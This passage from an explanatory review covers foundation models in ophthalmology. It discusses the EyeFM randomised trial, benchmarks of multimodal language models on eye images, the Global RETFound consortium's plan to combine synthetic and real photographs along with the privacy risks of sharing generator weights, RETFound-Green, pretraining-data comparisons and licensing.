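All these scores came from stored images, with no doctor or patient involved, as was typical. *A systematic review of vision and vision-language foundation models in ophthalmology* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covered the literature up to July 2025 and found ten studies that met its criteria, none of which was a randomised trial.

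*An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2025) reported a randomised trial of EyeFM, a multimodal assistant that reads eye images, answers questions about them and drafts reports. Keane was one of its many authors. The developers trained EyeFM on 14.5 million images of five kinds. According to *Foundation Models in Diagnosis of Ophthalmic Diseases* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one encoder handles all five kinds, and the developers connected it to the language model Llama using images paired with clinical reports. VisionFM had no such shared encoder.

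The trial took place at one screening centre in China and enrolled 668 people at high risk of retinal disease. Their average age was 57.5, and 79.5% were men. Eight of the 16 ophthalmologists who assessed them used EyeFM, and the other eight worked as usual.

| Outcome | With EyeFM | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 92.2% | 75.4% |
| Correct referral decision | 92.2% | 80.5% |
| Patient followed self-care advice | 70.1% | 49.1% |
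| Patient followed referral advice | 33.7% | 20.2% |

Doctors with EyeFM made one more correct diagnosis for every six patients than doctors without it. The gain was larger for macular disease that needed referral, which doctors usually confirm with OCT. Working from fundus photographs alone, doctors with EyeFM were right in 85.9% of these cases and doctors without it in 57.5%. Clinics that cannot afford an OCT machine might therefore benefit most. But even in the EyeFM group, two thirds of the patients whom doctors advised to see a specialist did not follow the advice, which limits the benefit of better diagnosis.

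In a separate study, 44 ophthalmologists in several countries read images with and without EyeFM. They detected 86.7% of the diabetic retinopathy cases that needed referral with it, and 74.5% without it. The benefit is therefore less likely to be limited to one centre, although reading images for a study is different from treating patients.

Four of Keane's Moorfields colleagues assessed the trial in Ashraf, Adams and colleagues (2026), *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology*, a commissioned commentary without external peer review. They welcomed it as "rare prospective evidence" and noted that doctors were better at confirming that an eye was normal, while EyeFM was better at finding abnormalities. They also pointed out that the trial covered mainly common diseases and did not follow patients for long enough to see whether EyeFM saved anyone's sight. They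 interpreted the trial's score for written reports as rising from 33 to 37. The trial's abstract also describes an improvement, but lists the two figures in an order that would normally mean the EyeFM group scored 33.

With only eight doctors in each group, differences in skill could account for part of the gap, however many patients they saw. The doctors in the comparison group were unaided, so the trial also doesn't show whether the help had to come from a foundation model. The same team's earlier system, DeepDR-LLM, combined a deep-learning system for retinal images with a language model. *Multimodal natural language processing in ophthalmology* (2026) reports that DeepDR-LLM raised primary care doctors' accuracy at identifying diabetic retinopathy in need of referral from 81.0% to 92.3%. The doctors and diseases were different, so the two results don't show which system is better. A trial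 that gave one group EyeFM and the other a good single-purpose tool would more directly test Keane and his co-authors' argument.

### Language models and eye images

Research on language models was even further from the clinic. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 187 studies published up to November 2024. Of these, 90.9% tested a version of ChatGPT and 89.8% used only text, although ophthalmology depends on images. Only 24.1% clearly used data from real patients, and four studies tested a model in a working clinic. Five examined whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, a check described as essential in the 2024 reviews.

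The reviewers pooled 28 measurements of diagnostic accuracy and got an average of 59.4%, but the studies differed so much that the figure means little. The older GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 in the pooled results, probably because the studies tested the models on cases of different difficulty.

Open models appeared in only 13.4% of the studies. They appeared in 17 of the 22 studies in which researchers modified a model or built it into a new system, but in 8 of the 165 in which they tested a model as it was. This fits the 2024 argument that hospitals need access to a model's weights to adapt it.

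*How Far Have Large Language Models Advanced in Ophthalmology?* (Kim, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a later review, covered 91 articles published up to April 2025. Of these, 23% used images, a higher share than in the earlier review, though the two reviews had different selection criteria. Two studies had reached a prospective pilot.

Results on images were very poor at first. In one early test, GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 to accept pictures, made the right diagnosis from 13.7% of fundus photographs. Later models did much better. In *Benchmark evaluation of multi-modal large language models for ophthalmic diagnosis in real world*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 295 difficult cases from two medical journals. Two ophthalmologists scored the answers from 1 to 5. On retinal disease, GPT-4o averaged 4.01 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 3.71. Each case came with a written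 description, so the scores do not show how much the models got from the image. The journals published the cases in 2023 and 2024, so some may have been in the models' training data. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were well out of date when the results appeared in June 2026.

*Evaluating multimodal large language models for differential diagnosis of high myopia versus high myopia with Glaucoma* (July 2026) reported on a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Severe short-sightedness changes the optic nerve in ways that resemble glaucoma, and doctors find the two hard to tell apart. The model classified 83 of 100 patients correctly. Half of the 100 had glaucoma, so guessing would have scored about 50%. With so few patients, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%.

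An October study, *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia* (2026), did separate the contribution of the image from that of the text. A commercial model had to distinguish tumours on the surface of the eye from harmless growths. It was right in 60.0% of cases when given an expert's written description, 70.0% when given photographs and 78.9% when given both. With both, it still missed 17.5% of the tumours, and the researchers did not measure how many an ophthalmologist would have missed in the same cases.

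## Data, scale and open release after RETFound, 2024–2026

When Moorfields announced RETFound, Yukun Zhou said in the hospital's *Moorfields launch AI model to boost global research into reducing blindness* that data "representing the ethnic diversity of London" had made the model a valuable base for researchers worldwide. But in *Building the world's first truly global medical foundation model*, a September 2025 letter in *Nature Medicine*, Tham and colleagues wrote that most foundation models learn from geographically "narrow" data and may work less well in the regions those data leave out. They announced Global RETFound, a new model for fundus photographs, which Keane supervises jointly with Carol Cheung of the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

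Paul Nderitu, a retina specialist in Keane's group, told Evans for *AI Without Borders* (2025) that the idea came from a discussion with colleagues from Singapore and Hong Kong at the 2024 annual conference of the Association for Research in Vision and Ophthalmology (ARVO). Recruiting partners and writing the software took about a year.

### The target and the count

Tham and colleagues aimed for over 100 million photographs from more than 100 countries, but in September 2025 they had only a list of partners.

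| | Partners | Countries | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | None stated | Over 100 | Over 100 million |
| Recruited by September 2025 | Over 100 study groups | Over 65 | No count published |
| Recruited by May 2026 | 203 | 74 | No count published |

Some announcements blurred the difference between photographs the team had and those it hoped to collect. A release from CUHK (2025), the Hong Kong partner, described the model's development "using an unprecedented dataset of over 100 million" photographs, as if the team already had them. Eight months later, Eye on Optics' *Gathering retinal scans from afar* (2026) still described 100 million photographs as a goal.

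The target of 100 million photographs is also hard to interpret because the training set will mix real and synthetic photographs, and Tham and colleagues do not give the proportions. A computer can generate any number of synthetic photographs, so the total would mean little without the numbers of real photographs and patients.

### Two ways to contribute

Hospitals with suitable processors can keep their photographs. The consortium sends each of these hospitals software containing an image generator, such as a version of Stable Diffusion. This type of generator learns to remove random noise added to real pictures, so it can then turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. The hospital fine-tunes the generator on its own anonymised photographs, using details such as the patient's age or disease to guide it. It then sends the centre the generator's weights and a statistical summary of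 its patients. The centre uses both to make synthetic photographs with a similar mix of patients.

Hospitals that lack the processors or staff to fine-tune a generator send de-identified photographs to a secure cloud platform. The central team fine-tunes a generator for them there and adds both the real and synthetic photographs to the training set.

Keane said in Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Quest to build the first medical AI foundation model* that combining the two would produce a representative dataset "without compromising security". The arrangement lets poorer hospitals take part, but those with the least equipment have to hand over real photographs. The consortium has started to work on this problem. According to Eye on Optics, it tested a portable processor in Rwanda that could help such centres contribute. If the device works elsewhere, more hospitals could keep their photographs on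 site.

### What the weights can reveal

Tham and colleagues promise that under the first arrangement "no raw patient data will leave the institution". Nderitu went further and told Evans that it ensures "maximal patient anonymity". The promise about raw data is accurate, but it does not guarantee privacy, because image generators sometimes reproduce training images almost exactly. Unlike RETFound's encoder, a generator is designed to output photographs, and anyone who has its weights can run it as often as they like.

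In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues describe a way to measure the risk that medical foundation models memorise the private data they are fine-tuned on. They train two otherwise identical models, one with a particular image and one without it, and compare their errors on that image. If the model trained on the image has a lower error, the difference is due to its having seen the image. This shows that the model kept some trace of the image, but not that an attacker could recover all of it. The researchers found memorisation in every combination of model and dataset they tested.

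The consortium has published no such audit of its own generators. It relies on anonymising the photographs first, and on secure transfer and legal agreements. The last two restrict who can misuse the weights but do not change what the weights contain. Removing the name from a photograph gives limited protection, because the pattern of blood vessels differs from eye to eye, and someone with another photograph of the same patient could in principle match the two. Tham and colleagues do not mention differential privacy, a technical defence that limits how much any one image can influence the weights, usually with some loss of quality.

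Even with these problems, sending weights to one trusted centre is probably safer than sending the photographs. But that is a weaker claim than maximal anonymity, and hospitals deciding whether to join would need the audit to know how much safer it is.

### Rare diseases in synthetic photographs

A generator can learn only from the images its hospital holds. If a hospital has 50,000 photographs, 20 of which show a rare inherited disease, and makes a million synthetic photographs in the same proportions, about 400 will be labelled with that disease, all derived from the same 20 originals. The generator may copy those originals closely, which adds no new information and compromises the patients' privacy, or it may blend them with more common diseases and get the signs wrong. Rarity alone does not predict copying, since Parampottupadam and colleagues found that the rarest class was not the one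 their models memorised most. The generator can also produce the disease on request only if the hospital has labelled it, so the shortage of labels that self-supervised learning was supposed to work around partly returns.

Synthetic fundus photographs are also difficult to check. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Deep Features from Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for judging whether they are anatomically accurate. The researchers tried using RETFound's features to keep their generator's output clinically realistic. The idea is sensible, but the generator can omit a clinical sign without penalty if RETFound overlooks it.

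The consortium's main answer is to test the finished model on real photographs from datasets not used in the original training. These tests should reveal anything false the model has learned about common diseases from synthetic images. They will reveal a failure on a rare disease only if the test data contain enough cases, and Tham and colleagues list mostly common conditions for evaluation, such as glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy. They also cite earlier studies in which synthetic images improved results for under-represented groups. Those studies are a reason to try the method, but they don't show that a generator trained in one hospital will render that hospital's rarest diseases correctly.

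### Results by December 2026

Nderitu presented a first version, Global RETFound Beta, at the ARVO meeting in May 2026. Ophthalmology Times' *ARVO 2026* (2026) reported that it outperformed existing models at detecting eye and systemic disease, predicting a person's age from a photograph and extracting measurements from the retina. The report gave no scores and did not name the other models or the test datasets. Those details matter because the models' ranking in the 2025 comparisons changed with the task and perhaps with the fine-tuning settings.

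The result for age is the hardest to interpret. Doctors already know their patients' ages, so researchers are interested in the gap between predicted and real age, which might be a sign of poor health. A model that predicted age perfectly would leave no gap to study, so better age prediction is not automatically more useful. Yukun Zhou presented evidence at the same meeting that retinal-age models trained in one country can lose accuracy in another (Moorfields BRC, *ARVO*, 2026). Cimberle and Wagner (2026), in *Studies show strength, limitations of retinal age as biomarker of systemic diseases*, also reported work at Moorfields and UCL that found limits to the reliability of current models.

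By early December 2026 the consortium had published the letter announcing the project, but no paper with results and no weights. Nderitu said in October 2025 that a paper on the study protocol was in preparation. In his most recent account, in The Ophthalmologist in 2026, Keane said the team was still evaluating the model and would make it free for non-commercial research. He described the project as part of his work on health equity, meant to bring the expertise of centres like Moorfields to places with little or no access to care. Until the consortium releases the weights, nobody outside it can check whether the model does better in those places.

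### A model trained for under $100

Other work from these years gives reason to doubt that the number of photographs is the main obstacle. Engelmann and Bernabeu, then at the University of Edinburgh, trained RETFound-Green on 75,000 public photographs, a twelfth as many as were used for the fundus version of RETFound. They estimate that training RETFound cost over $10,000, while training RETFound-Green cost less than $100 and used about 400 times less computing. Justin Engelmann has since presented work as a member of Keane's lab.

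They argued that masked autoencoding, which teaches a model to restore missing pixels, suits everyday pictures, where a dog looks nothing like a car, better than retinal images, where a diseased eye may differ from a healthy one only by a few tiny specks. RETFound-Green instead learned by restoring tokens, the numbers a network uses to represent parts of an image more abstractly. Like RETFound, it started from a network already trained on everyday images, but it received photographs at a higher resolution. A version trained at RETFound's resolution still did well, so the extra detail does not explain the whole result.

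In the 2024 preprint RETFound-Green was best in 68 of 119 comparisons, against 13 for RETFound. Another 21 went to DERETFound, a model whose developers had supplemented 150,000 public photographs with over a million synthetic ones. But 33 of the 68 wins came from an exercise in which the researchers compressed each photograph's features to two numbers and checked how well those separated the diseases. That says something about the features, but no clinic would diagnose patients this way. The published version, *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2025), added datasets, and its counts replace the earlier ones:

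| Statistically significant wins | RETFound-Green | DERETFound | RETFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification tasks | 36 | 11 | 7 |
| Separating diseases with two numbers | 42 | 2 | 1 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, trained on one dataset and tested on another | 41 | 17 | 6 |

The third row is the most relevant to Global RETFound because it involves a change of population. In the preprint, RETFound-Green and DERETFound had tied in that row with 10 wins each. The win counts exaggerate the certainty because Engelmann and Bernabeu tested for significance across 100 resamples of the same test images, much as Hou and colleagues had done when comparing RETFound with DINOv2. A win can also reflect a very small difference in performance.

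Even so, a better training method seems to have made up for having far fewer photographs. DERETFound's synthetic pictures seem not to have been worth the extra computing, because generating them pushed its computing needs about 45% above RETFound's, and RETFound-Green did better with half of the same real photographs. RETFound-Green's method might do better still with 100 million photographs, and Engelmann and Bernabeu suggest scaling it up, but nobody has yet tried.

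### London and Shanghai compared

Keane's own group ran the most direct test of the case for wider data. In *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* (2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues, with Keane as last author, trained matching models on 904,170 photographs from Moorfields and the same number from a diabetes screening programme in Shanghai. The Moorfields patients had an average age of 69, came from many ethnic groups and often had eye disease, while the Shanghai participants were all Chinese, had an average age of 47 and were mostly healthier.

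The two models performed similarly in most comparisons. If training on narrow data had limited them, each should have done best on tasks from the place that supplied its training data. On the Shanghai tasks, the researchers found no significant difference in any of 12 comparisons. On the Moorfields tasks, the Moorfields model did better in three of 12, all predictions of stroke. On public datasets from several countries, the models were level in 18 of 24 comparisons, and each did better in three.

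Age was the exception. People under 40 supplied 27.9% of the Shanghai photographs and 1.5% of the Moorfields ones, and people over 70 supplied 3.6% and 51.8% respectively. In linear probing for diabetic retinopathy, the Shanghai model's AUROC was 0.073 higher in younger patients and 0.047 lower in older ones. The researchers found no comparable pattern for sex or ethnicity. Adding synthetic photographs of the underrepresented ages reduced the unfairness, which is the best evidence so far for that part of the Global RETFound plan.

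These findings weaken but don't refute the argument that a model's original training must include every population it will be used on. The researchers adapted each model with labelled photographs from the place where they tested it, which may have made up for what the original training lacked. Many hospitals have no such labels. RETFound's performance fell on UK Biobank in a harder test, in which the team applied a model fine-tuned at Moorfields to new people without further training. Zhou and colleagues also compared only two cities, and tested fairness on two diabetic eye diseases. Still, if the labelled data used for adaptation matter most, a larger collection of unlabelled photographs won't by itself prevent another such drop. The study suggests that people choosing what data to collect should check which age groups are missing before they consider how many countries are represented.

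### Learning from doctors' reports

In 2024 Keane and his co-authors saw the lack of written reports as an obstacle. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice*, found such reports in a Chinese telemedicine programme. Its 162 local institutions had sent photographs to a national eye centre, whose senior ophthalmologists wrote back with their findings and advice. The team trained a model called ReVision on 485,980 of these photographs, about half as many as were used to train RETFound. Keane and Zhou were among the co-authors.

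One part of ReVision turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training moves each photograph's numbers closer to those of its own report and further from those of unrelated reports. Unlike with RETFound, a user can then classify a new photograph without any labelled examples, by typing "normal fundus" and "diabetic retinopathy" and seeing which phrase's numbers are closer to the photograph's.

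Used this way, ReVision averaged an AUROC of 0.946 on 12 public datasets, and on 11 of them it matched or beat a RETFound model fine-tuned for the task. Guo and colleagues had simplified some of the tests, for example by asking whether diabetic retinopathy was present instead of how severe it was. ReVision also did well on the harder task of grading its severity. On two datasets, ReVision with only linear probing on a tenth of the labels beat RETFound fine-tuned on all the labels. In a separate study, ReVision's help in reading images raised the diagnostic accuracy of 33 ophthalmologists from 58.4% to 73.2%.

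Guo and colleagues take the results as support for using real pairs of images and reports over synthetic data. Their comparison does not isolate that factor, because ReVision learned from text and DERETFound, which was built on synthetic photographs, did not. The comparison does make it plausible that half a million photographs with a specialist's opinion attached can be more useful than a larger number without one. Global RETFound plans to collect demographics and selected disease labels as metadata, but not reports.

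Keane's lab is also trying to get more information from each patient. Its RETFound Plus model, presented at ARVO in 2026, learns from how a person's retina changes between visits, according to Moorfields BRC. The lab says the model predicts disease progression better and is more accurate across several ethnic groups. If those results are confirmed, the group may already have some of the information it wants from more countries in its existing patients' records.

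### What "open" allows

RETFound's weights are free to download, with conditions. The group has since trained a version based on DINOv3, and Zhou's *Model Card for RETFound_DINOv3* requires users to log in, share their contact details and accept terms. The licence, CC BY-NC, lets people copy, adapt and share the weights if they credit the makers and do not use them mainly for commercial gain. Global RETFound will use the same licence.

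University researchers benefit most from the free weights, since they can skip the original training. Nderitu also expects poorer hospitals to benefit, because linear probing needs only modest equipment. But Engelmann and Bernabeu could not install the original RETFound in a secure Scottish research facility, because it needed an outdated version of the Python programming language that the IT team considered a security risk. Keane's group updated the software in 2025.

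Open weights also do not make the research repeatable. Anyone can obtain the photographs used to train RETFound-Green and retrain it, but most of RETFound's came from Moorfields' private records. Access to AlzEye is even more restricted, because its data-sharing agreements allow only its own research team to analyse the individual health records directly, although the team accepts collaborations. Outsiders can test RETFound's predictions of heart disease and stroke on other data, such as UK Biobank, but they cannot independently rerun the AlzEye tests in which it did best.

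A company that wants to sell a screening tool built on RETFound needs separate permission, as does a hospital that wants to make a commercial product. A hospital that uses such a tool free of charge on its own patients may be within the licence, but it would usually still have to meet medical device rules. A company tends to do that regulatory work, as with the DeepMind system. The licence therefore makes it easier to do research with RETFound than to bring a tool to patients.

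Keane also has a commercial interest. He told The Ophthalmologist that his company, Cascader, intends in the long term to build a portfolio of AI tools, including some that detect systemic disease. The consortium has announced no arrangement with Cascader, but Tham and colleagues do not say who could grant a commercial licence or whether hospitals that contributed photographs would share the income. A clinic in Rwanda could help train the model and still need permission from abroad before a local company could sell a screening tool based on it.
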